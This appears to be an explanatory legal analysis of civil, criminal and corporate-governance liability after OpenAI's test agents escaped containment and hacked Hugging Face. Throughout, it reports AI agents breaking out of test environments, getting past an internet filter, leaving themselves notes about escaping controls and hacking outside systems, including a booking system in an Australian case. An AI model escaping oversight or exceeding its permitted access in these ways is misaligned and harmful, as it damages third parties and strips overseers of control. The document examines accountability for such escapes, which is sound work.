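AB 316 does not make clear whether OpenAI could argue that the agents' decision was so unexpected that it broke the chain of causation between the test and the harm. The law bars defenses based on autonomy but permits those based on causation and foreseeability, and this argument involves both. If judges let defendants relabel an autonomy defense as one about causation or foreseeability, the law would have almost no effect. A sensible reading is that OpenAI may offer evidence that this kind of harm was unforeseeable, but may not use the agents' autonomy as an excuse in itself.

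The law would have more practical effect in cases involving both a developer and a user. In an Australian case that Axios describes, a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Under a law like California's, the man and the developer could still blame each other, but neither could avoid liability by blaming the agent.

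AB 316 does not help LASST with its most difficult tasks, which are proving that OpenAI acted knowingly and that LASST lost money. It also creates no new right to sue.

### Negligence or strict liability

Hugging Face would be a much stronger claimant than LASST. As the owner of the computers, it could sue directly under the CDAFA and recover the cost of checking and repairing its systems. It too would have to prove knowledge, so it would probably add a claim without that requirement, such as negligence or strict liability.

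The case for negligence rests mainly on precautions OpenAI could have taken. OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It may have had to switch off the filters that block hacking to measure what the models could do, but it did not have to stop watching for agents that left the test. It also restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service.

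American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose keeping the tests closed for two more weeks would have cost OpenAI $2 million, and a break-in would cost outsiders $50 million. If staff should have seen a one-in-ten chance of a break-in, the expected harm was $5 million and restarting was careless. If the apparent chance was one in a hundred, the expected harm was only $500,000 and restarting was reasonable. The main dispute would be over how likely another escape looked on 7 July, since the earlier escapes raised the apparent risk and the repairs lowered it.

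OpenAI has reasonable answers. It had designed the test environment to be isolated and had fixed the problems it found, and the agents then used a previously unknown flaw. It could add that testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is itself a form of care.

Even if OpenAI was careless, Hugging Face might be unable to recover its losses because of the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses that had lost income because of a leak at a nearby gas-storage site. OpenAI could argue that the rule also covers the cost of investigating a hack. Hugging Face would reply that the agents changed its systems and so damaged its property.

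Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI was careless, which is hard to do without OpenAI's internal records. Running hundreds of hacking agents with their safeguards switched off is not a common activity, and Hugging Face had no say in it. If OpenAI had to pay for every escape, it would have to treat outsiders' losses as a cost of its tests. It might run fewer tests, or run them on computers with no outside connection.

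But if OpenAI's usual safeguards would have caught the attack, then taking care would have been enough to stop it, which counts against strict liability. Courts have developed the rule around physical dangers, and the agents injured nobody. OpenAI could also argue that strict liability would discourage tests that protect the public, although a developer could still run them if it were willing to pay for any damage.

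Negligence fits this attack better than strict liability does, because a jury could call specific decisions in the published record careless. The argument for strict liability would be stronger if a developer had kept its monitoring on, stopped at the first warning and still lost control. A negligence claim would then fail, and the victim would bear the loss unless some other rule applied.

### Why Hugging Face has not sued

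Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's suit. It has not brought its own and is not known to have said why. The two companies have cooperated since July, and in the headline of its incident announcement, OpenAI (2026) presented them as partners in the response. OpenAI is also a customer of Hugging Face, whose business depends on AI developers using its platform.

A lawsuit would also let OpenAI's lawyers demand Hugging Face's internal records and question its staff about the flaws that the agents exploited. Hugging Face might be able to prove only modest losses, since the agents do not appear to have destroyed data or interrupted its service for long. OpenAI may have privately agreed to pay something, but there is no public evidence of this.

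Hugging Face probably has until July 2029 to sue under the CDAFA, which generally allows civil claims within three years of the act or of the discovery of the damage. If LASST or a state obtains damaging documents from OpenAI before then, Hugging Face could use any that become public.

### Florida's motion to halt new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, before the attack. His suit is mainly about ChatGPT and includes claims of negligence, defective design and deceptive trade practices. According to the privacy group EPIC, it also asks the court to find that selling ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. He is suing under a state law that lets him enforce consumer protection in the public interest, so he does not need to show a loss like LASST's.

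OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction while the case continues. It would bar OpenAI from developing new models unless an independent third party had approved the safeguards, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop OpenAI from describing the product as safe.

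Uthmeier relies heavily on statements by OpenAI's own leaders, and writes in the motion that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* lists several of the statements he quotes. Paul Christiano, a new board member, said he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control.

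These statements make it hard for OpenAI to call the danger imaginary, but they do not amount to consent. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a party normally has to show that it is likely to win the case, that it faces harm which money could not repair, and that the order would serve the public interest. Uthmeier's request about new models has three weaknesses:

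- **The connection to his case.** His complaint is about a chatbot sold to people in Florida. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI did not sell to anyone, and the attack came after he filed the complaint. A court may refuse temporary relief for a problem that is not part of the underlying suit, although he could ask to amend it.
- **The approval.** A judge would have to decide who was qualified to approve the safeguards and what standard to apply. Judges often appoint outside experts to monitor companies, but they usually have a legal standard to measure the company against.
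- **The territory.** Florida's consumer-protection law provides for injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", and OpenAI is based in California. A Florida judge could more easily stop OpenAI from offering a new model to people in Florida than stop it from training one elsewhere.

The requests about minors and advertising are much closer to the original complaint and have a better chance of being granted. Uthmeier's requests on the control of AI agents go considerably further than LASST's. The order he seeks could stop work that endangers nobody, while LASST's might not prevent an accidental repeat of what happened in July.

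The two cases also conflict on a point of fact. The National Law Review quotes the motion as saying that OpenAI's agents carried out dozens of hacks "all without the Defendants' knowledge". That supports Uthmeier's argument that OpenAI has lost control of its products, but LASST has to prove the opposite under the CDAFA.

Uthmeier's suit could be expensive for OpenAI even if he doesn't get the injunction. He seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of that state's law, which at $5,000 each led to a $375 million penalty. The same number of violations at Florida's maximum would come to $750 million. Altman, whom Uthmeier is suing personally, has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no power over him.

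The judge had not ruled on the motion when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* at the end of September. There is no known ruling since then on the motion or in LASST's case.

### Government inquiries

In June, before the attack, a group of 42 state attorneys general issued a subpoena to OpenAI. After the attack, more than a dozen attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents about Hugging Face, Axios reports. A company that destroys evidence after receiving such a request can face penalties in a later case, but the request is not an accusation.

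The FTC and the Senate have also opened inquiries. The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents and can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. A Senate committee can compel testimony but cannot fine a company or order compensation. Either body could ask the staff who were on call on 27 June why they let the test continue.

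## Criminal liability when no person intended the act

Every known case over the Hugging Face attack is civil. In early October 2026, a Reuters report published by CNA, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, described an FTC inquiry into AI developers as the first official US enforcement action on rogue agents. No prosecutor is known to have charged a developer over a loss of control since then. Florida is criminally investigating OpenAI, but according to FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the investigation followed an accused shooter's conversation with ChatGPT, so it concerns a user's alleged crime.

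A human hacker who did what OpenAI's agents did would probably face federal charges. But most crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a wrongful act, and when AI agents commit the act, there may be no person who had that state of mind.

Suppose a developer switches off its agents' safeguards to measure how well they can hack. Agents have already escaped from the test environment twice, and each time staff repaired it and restarted the tests. The third time, the agents break into another company, copy private files and alter a database, and the victim spends $2 million on repairs. Nobody at the developer ordered or wanted the break-in. Whether the developer has committed a crime depends on how the law attributes a state of mind to a company, and legislators and scholars have proposed several answers.

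### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It applies to companies as well as individuals, because the U.S. Code defines "person" to include a corporation. Four of its offences could fit a break-in by AI agents:

- **Obtaining information** by intentionally entering a computer without authorisation. A first offence usually carries up to one year in prison, or five if the offender acted for commercial gain or the information was worth more than $5,000.
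- **Reckless damage** after intentional entry, which carries up to five years if victims lose at least $5,000.
- **Damage and loss** after intentional entry, even if the offender was not reckless about the damage. The maximum is one year.
- **Sending harmful code**, which means knowingly sending a program or command and intentionally causing damage with it. The maximum is ten years if victims lose at least $5,000.

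Three of the four offences require intentional entry. The fourth, sending harmful code, requires an intention to cause damage instead. None of them covers a company whose agents get into someone else's computer by accident.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a prosecution is still possible. They say a company that disables safeguards on a capable model and leaves it some connection to outside networks may be reckless, and that recklessness is enough for one of the offences. But in that offence recklessness applies to the damage, and the entry must still be intentional. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in part of the Act in 1986 to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless entry, according to the Senate committee's report.

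Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in which the defendant deliberately sent code to other people's machines. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university and government computers and done more damage than he intended. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had allegedly damaged a customer's car. The developer in the example, by contrast, tried to keep its agents away from other people's machines. The cases therefore help a prosecutor when only the damage was unintended, but not when the entry was unintended too.

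A commentator at the legal news site Above the Law also doubts that OpenAI's test was criminally reckless. The commentator compares it to a crash test in which engineers remove the brakes to see what happens, and notes that companies routinely remove guardrails to measure a model's hacking ability. The comparison is reasonable for the decision to run the test, but less so for a decision to run it again after agents have already escaped.

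In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. According to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order may lead to more investigations, but it relies on existing statutes and creates no new offence. A developer could point to a Justice Department policy, described in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), against charging people for good-faith security research. That policy would apply poorly to a company whose AI agents entered the systems of a business that had no part in the research.

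If a prosecutor did win, the fine might be modest. Under general federal law, a company convicted of a felony can be fined up to $500,000 or twice the victims' loss, whichever is more, so the maximum in the example is $4 million. Forfeiture could cost a developer far more. The CFAA requires the judge to take any personal property that the offender used to commit the crime, and the forfeiture statute it refers to covers intangible property. Read literally, these provisions could cover the model itself, though no court is known to have ordered a model forfeited.

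Victims have two years to bring a civil claim under the CFAA. The Act bars claims for "the negligent design or manufacture" of software, and a developer would cite that exclusion in its defence.

### From an employee's guilt to the company's

American law usually convicts a company by attributing an employee's crime to it, under a rule called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). The prosecution has to prove three things:

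1. An employee, or another person acting for the company, committed the crime with the required state of mind.
2. That person was acting within the scope of the job.
3. The person meant, at least partly, to benefit the company.

A company can be guilty of a crime committed by a junior employee, even if it had forbidden the conduct. In the 1909 case that established the rule, a railway was liable for illegal rebates its traffic managers gave to a sugar company. If an engineer deliberately let AI agents into an outside system to improve a product, the developer could be guilty despite a written policy against doing so.

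English law is narrower and generally requires a senior manager to have committed the offence. Neither country's rule can establish guilt if the only "employee" involved is software. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, corporate guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", and in the example no employee intended a break-in. California bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but only in civil cases.

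Prosecutors sometimes try to combine what several employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for not reporting a customer's cash withdrawals. The customer had cashed several cheques at a time, each for less than the $10,000 reporting limit. The trial judge told jurors to add the employees' knowledge together, so that if each of three employees knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it.

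This "collective knowledge" doctrine seems well suited to AI developers, because one team may disable the safeguards, another may notice an escape and a third may approve the next test. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, uses the term "many hands" problem for cases where many people contribute to a bad outcome and no single person is clearly responsible.

But other courts have been reluctant to adopt the doctrine, because it can convict a company when no employee did anything wrong. The Bank of New England case is also narrower than the judge's instruction suggests, since there was evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report. Even if a court accepted the doctrine, there would still be a problem under the CFAA, because adding up what employees knew may show that the company understood the risk of another escape but does not show that anyone intended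 to enter the victim's computers.

Internal documents could provide the missing evidence of intent. A message in which an engineer wrote "let them out and see what they can reach" would change the case completely. Records of earlier escapes would be weaker evidence of intent, although they might support an allegation of wilful blindness like LASST's.

The accusations against OpenAI show why such records matter. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference may not matter in a civil case, but a prosecutor would need to show at least that someone had ignored the signs. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, Senator Josh Hawley has gone further, writing that OpenAI knew its agents were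 misbehaving and let the tests continue. METR's review left that open.

Records produced by the agents are less useful as evidence of the company's intent. Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. Such notes help establish what the agent did, but they are evidence of the company's intent only if a member of staff read them and let the agent carry on.

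Cohen and colleagues advise developers to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. A good record can rebut an accusation of recklessness, but one showing that a manager approved a third test without asking why the first two had failed becomes evidence for the prosecution.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

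Another approach is to criminalize the company's poor precautions instead of looking for a guilty employee. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe 2026, Tech Policy Press) contains the most detailed proposal of this kind for AI. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system and that the system caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, but not that the system or anyone else intended the harm.

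The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe calls this "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". Deployment would include internal use, so a developer could be guilty over a model it had never sold, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

In the example, the prosecution would easily prove that the agents caused the harm. The trial would be about the developer's precautions, and the developer would have to justify running a third test after two repairs had failed to contain the agents. It might be able to do so if it had also added live monitoring and an automatic cut-off, but probably not if it had only patched the hole that the agents used last time.

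The closest American precedents are about individuals. In 1943 and 1975 the Supreme Court upheld convictions of company presidents for selling adulterated or misbranded goods, without proof that they knew about the violations. The 1975 case, *United States v. Park*, involved rats in a supermarket chain's warehouse, and the president was fined $250. The Court accepted that an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation would have a defence. These cases carried light penalties, so they are weak support for convicting a corporation of a serious crime.

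A stronger precedent is the federal law that makes it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 in a case about such failures. But because the failure must be wilful, prosecutors still have to prove a guilty state of mind, which Slabe would not require.

His main model is the UK offence of failure to prevent fraud, which has been in force since September 2025. It applies to large organisations, meaning those that meet two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The prosecution must prove that a person associated with the organisation, such as an employee, agent or subsidiary, committed one of a list of frauds and intended to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures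 to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

The UK offence would not apply to the example. An AI agent is not a person, so it cannot be an associated person, and the list of frauds does not include breaking into a computer. The offence requires a human fraudster, though not a senior one. Slabe's proposal removes this requirement, which makes it a much larger change than its British model suggests.

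The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would instead repair the existing American rule. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, courts would treat the system's conduct as the company's own and infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour. Slabe objects that a pattern can be hard to prove, and that a company with excellent safeguards would be as guilty as one with none. The second objection is more serious, because a developer can do more to improve its precautions than to guarantee what its agents will do.

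Florida may legislate before Congress does. In September 2026 the state's attorney general, Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the penalties would apply to companies with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, and could include fines, restitution and court-ordered monitoring. The headline of CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* also lists suspension from the state.

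Uthmeier announced the plan without releasing a bill's full text, so it is unclear whether a careful company would have a defence. In his current investigation he still asks about human intent, including how much executives knew about their chatbots' behaviour, as quoted in WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

### Systems intentionality

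Australian lawyers have developed a way to find intent in the company itself. Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that a company thinks and acts through its systems, so its systems show its state of mind. Under this approach, which she calls "systems intentionality", a court would look at what a procedure was likely to produce and whether the company kept using it once that likely result was clear.

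The High Court of Australia considered systems intentionality in a 2024 civil case, *Productivity Partners v. ACCC*. A vocational college had removed two checks on new enrolments, knowing this made recruiters more likely to sign up unsuitable students, who then owed the government for courses they would never finish. The college lost, and some of the judges drew on Bant's account. Systems intentionality has less support in criminal cases, where proof of intent usually matters most. Australia's federal criminal code separately allows a court to find fault in a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated a crime.

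Like the developer in the example, the college removed a safeguard while knowing the risk. But the college profited from the bad enrolments, whereas the developer gained nothing from the break-in and had built its test environment to prevent one. A court could reasonably find that the developer was reckless about escapes when it restarted the tests. It could not easily infer an intention to hack outsiders from a system designed to contain agents, unless the containment was a sham.

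The table shows how the result might change if the developer's staff had behaved differently.

| Test | Staff repaired the environment and restarted | Staff restarted without repairing it | An engineer wanted the agents to break in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA with respondeat superior | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty, because nobody intended the entry | Guilty, if the engineer acted partly for the company |
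| Slabe's proposed offence | Depends on the quality of the repairs | Almost certainly guilty | Guilty, unless reasonable controls on staff were in place |
| UK failure to prevent fraud | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless the engineer also committed a listed fraud |
| Systems intentionality | Recklessness arguable | Recklessness likely; intent arguable | The engineer's intent may be enough without this theory |

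The CFAA treats the careful developer and the careless one alike, which is the best argument for a new offence.

### Arthur Andersen and deferred prosecution

A criminal charge can destroy a company before the courts finally decide whether it is guilty. In March 2002, prosecutors announced an indictment accusing Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, of persuading staff to destroy documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed. Andersen's clients started leaving in large numbers before the trial. Public companies need an auditor that investors trust, and a firm convicted of a felony cannot practise before the SEC.

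While deliberating, the jurors asked whether they all had to agree on which employee had acted corruptly. The judge said they did not, and in June they convicted Andersen. The firm stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. In October the judge sentenced it to a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, which was trivial compared with the loss of its business. Most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work.

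In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The reversal came too late to help the firm, because almost nothing of it was left.

Prosecutors used deferred prosecution agreements occasionally before Andersen and far more often afterwards. Under such an agreement, the prosecutor files a charge and suspends it, usually for about three years, while the company pays a penalty, cooperates and changes its practices. If the company complies, the prosecutor drops the charge. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG, which had sold unlawful tax shelters, agreed to pay $456 million under one of these agreements and stayed in business.

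A deferred prosecution agreement with an AI developer could require live monitoring of hacking tests, outside inspection and prompt reports of every escape. A judge in a civil case could order similar measures, but a deferred charge gives the company a stronger reason to comply, provided the threat of prosecution is credible. Boeing signed a $2.5 billion agreement in 2021 over its 737 MAX aircraft, two of which had crashed and killed 346 people. The Justice Department said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, but it settled with the company again in 2025 and a judge dismissed the charge.

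Prosecutors may also have overestimated the risk that a conviction will destroy a company because of what happened to Andersen. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff studied publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Andersen was unusual because it could not work without its professional standing. An AI developer needs no comparable licence, though a federal agency can stop awarding contracts to an indicted company, and lenders or large customers may leave. Dissolving a convicted company would take a separate case.

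### Objections to criminal liability

The most practical objection is that the threat of prosecution would discourage developers from disclosing incidents. Anthropic found three intrusions by its own models when it reviewed old test records after OpenAI's disclosure. Two of the three victims had not noticed, so the public might never have learned of those intrusions if Anthropic had kept quiet. A developer that expected criminal charges might look less carefully, or route its safety discussions through lawyers to keep them confidential.

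Supporters can reply that the law already rewards disclosure. Under Justice Department policy, a company that voluntarily reports its own offence, cooperates and repairs the harm can usually avoid prosecution. But it must report the offence before it is about to become public, and Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A defence of reasonable precautions gives developers another reason to monitor for escapes, because a company that had avoided doing so would struggle to prove due diligence.

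These replies are only partly convincing. California accuses OpenAI of telling investigators about more than 80 losses of control but refusing to give details, and OpenAI faced only civil liability there. A criminal law would work better if companies also had to report every serious escape and prosecutors could not use a prompt, honest report as evidence against the company that made it. Prosecutors could still use the underlying records, which a company has no constitutional right to withhold as self-incriminating.

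Another objection is that standards of care are unsettled, which is already a difficulty in negligence and matters more when a conviction is at stake. Slabe underestimates this problem when he writes that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about". A developer could follow the best practice of its day and still bear the burden of proving this to a jury after a disaster. Publishing standards would make the offence fairer, and so would limiting it at first to obvious failures, such as restarting a test with no monitoring after an escape.

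Critics also argue that civil liability is enough, since fines on a company fall on shareholders and workers who did nothing wrong. Slabe answers that damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and lets a judge supervise the company on probation. The case for prosecution is strongest when the victim hasn't sued, as with Hugging Face, because a prosecutor can bring charges anyway.

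An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that the threat of jail for executives would change the industry faster than any rule on corporations. That may be true, but the same gap in the CFAA protects executives. An executive who neither intended nor knew of a break-in has not committed the offence, and a prosecution brought mainly to frighten the industry would probably fail.

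## The duties of directors at OpenAI and Anthropic

Shareholders can sue directors for supervising a company badly, even if the directors committed no crime. Any money the shareholders win goes to the company, so such a suit may punish directors but does not compensate outsiders harmed by an escaped AI system. Delaware law governs the boards of both OpenAI's operating business and Anthropic, and Delaware's courts have spent thirty years working out how closely directors must watch a risky business. Each company also has a special body that is supposed to protect its mission from its investors. Fried and Reiter (2026) warn in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that such bodies can be worse than useless.

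### The oversight duty

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company accused of illegally paying doctors to refer patients to it. The affair cost Caremark about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent it. In 1996 a judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. He wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He also thought that a claim that directors had failed in this duty would be among the hardest in corporate law to win.

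The Delaware Supreme Court later settled on two ways to breach the duty:

1. The directors never try to set up a system for reporting and controlling serious risks.
2. They have a system, but consciously ignore its warnings or fail to monitor it.

Either way, the shareholders must prove bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were neglecting their job.

Few of these suits got past the first stage until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received reports of contamination for years. But no board committee dealt with food safety, no rule required managers to report on it to the board, and the minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Blue Bell pointed out that government inspectors visited its plants, but the Delaware Supreme Court said this did not show the board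 was paying attention. It let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The case settled for $60 million.

In 2021 a judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's board after the two 737 MAX crashes. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it. The judge also let a claim about ignored warnings proceed, because the directors had allegedly treated the first crash as a public relations problem and left the aircraft flying until the second. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

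### Why most oversight suits fail

Most Delaware companies have a charter clause that excuses directors from paying damages for carelessness, though the law doesn't let a company excuse bad faith. A board that tried to supervise the company but did it poorly will therefore usually win a lawsuit for damages.

Shareholders also have to allege specific facts before they can question witnesses or read internal emails. Because the claim belongs to the company, they must explain why the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to bring it, usually by showing that at least half of the directors face a serious risk of liability. They can ask for company records before suing, but in 2025 Delaware narrowed this right mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations. Minutes that record no discussion of a risk can still support the shareholders' claim, as they did in the Blue Bell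 case.

The closest precedent for AI agents is probably a failed suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. A judge dismissed the case in 2022 because two board committees had been responsible for the subject, and doing that job badly was not bad faith. He also noted that the hackers had broken the law, and that the directors had not let SolarWinds do so.

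OpenAI's directors would find that last point harder to make, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI and California alleges that the company itself violated state law.

No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

### OpenAI's board before and after July 2026

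Plaintiffs would have difficulty showing that OpenAI's board had no oversight system at all, because OpenAI has had a Safety and Security Committee since 2024. Blue Bell and Boeing had no equivalent. However, the committee can act only on problems it learns about.

OpenAI's staff saw several warnings between May and early July, but the public record does not show whether anybody told a director. Nor does it show whether OpenAI required staff to report escapes to the committee, or whether the committee had any say in restarting the hacking tests on 7 July. If OpenAI had no such reporting requirement, it would start to look like Blue Bell, where bad news reached the managers but not the board.

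The second kind of claim requires that directors knew about the warnings. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* that LASST alleges OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Both are accusations against the company, and an engineer's knowledge does not establish that a director acted in bad faith.

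Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report based on NBC News. If many of these happened before July, shareholders could accuse the directors of ignoring the list if they had seen it, or question the company's reporting system if nobody had shown it to them.

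After OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, no director could plausibly claim ignorance. A later escape therefore creates more legal risk for the board than the July attack. One occurred on 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. By then, however, OpenAI had already paused some training and tightened its controls. Courts require directors to make an honest effort, even if it fails. On the facts known so far, a claim over the September escape would probably fail too.

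Petrin suggests in *Corporate Accountability for AI* that successful lawsuits over AI can be red flags that oblige directors to pay closer attention. If California or LASST wins, OpenAI's board will find it harder to defend a later failure of oversight.

### Who could bring the suit

No shareholder is known to have sued OpenAI's directors over the attack. A shareholder could sue even though OpenAI is private, as Blue Bell was. One share is generally enough, provided the shareholder owned it when the directors failed in their duty.

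OpenAI's shareholders include Microsoft, investment funds, employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft and the funds have little to gain from suing the company's directors, since a public lawsuit could lower the value of their shares. The foundation would be suing nearly all of its own directors, who also sit on the company's board.

Anthropic now has many more potential plaintiffs, because its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. But people who first bought shares then cannot sue on the company's behalf over earlier events, such as the three intrusions by its models that Anthropic disclosed in July.

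Officers may be easier to hold liable than directors. In a 2023 McDonald's case, a Delaware judge held that officers owe an oversight duty within their own area of responsibility. Delaware also doesn't let a company excuse its officers from liability to the company for gross negligence. A shareholder might therefore have a better claim against the executive in charge of OpenAI's hacking tests than against a director who heard about them afterwards. The shareholder would still need the board to agree to the suit or a court to find that its agreement isn't required.

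Even a successful suit would recover only the company's own losses, such as penalties and legal costs, and insurers would normally pay. If the losses ran to billions, no director could cover them. The same problem arose when a Japanese court ordered former executives of the nuclear operator TEPCO to pay for the Fukushima disaster, a judgment that was later reversed.

### What the public benefit form changes

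OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

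Directors of an ordinary company can turn down a profitable but dangerous project, but they ultimately have to justify the decision as good for shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation don't need that justification, and they have almost as much freedom to approve the project. Under Delaware law, the way they balance shareholders' interests against other interests is acceptable if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve. One board could hold back a risky model and another could release it, and both would probably be safe from liability.

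Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected for Anthropic before its flotation, 2% would have been $30 billion, so listing its shares lowered the threshold to $2 million.

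Neither Hugging Face nor a member of the public could sue OpenAI's directors under this rule. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its corporate form permits directors to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. The 2% threshold does not apply to ordinary oversight claims.

### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its conversion in October 2025. Both supervise charities, and each obtained commitments in return. The main terms concerning safety are:

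- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
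- OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

On paper, these terms are much stronger than those of the usual public benefit corporation. A director who blocked a model worth billions could tell angry investors that the terms forbade considering their financial interests.

The July attack exposed a possible gap in the committee's authority. Its best-known power is over releases, but the main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI was only testing. Fried and Reiter describe the committee's veto more broadly, as covering any company "actions relating to safety and security". On that reading, the committee could have stopped the tests if it knew about them.

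The committee's independence is a bigger concern. Fried and Reiter found that the foundation had appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board, so the people who might want to release a model are mostly the same people who are supposed to stop its release. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, do not serve on the company's board. Two directors could question the others' decisions but could not outvote them.

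The attorneys general are still best placed to enforce the arrangement. Bonta is already suing both the foundation and the company, and in an extreme case Delaware's attorney general could ask a court to revoke a company's charter.

### Who can stop a model at Anthropic

Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors and are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a model's release, the trust would have to persuade the directors to vote against it or replace them with people who would.

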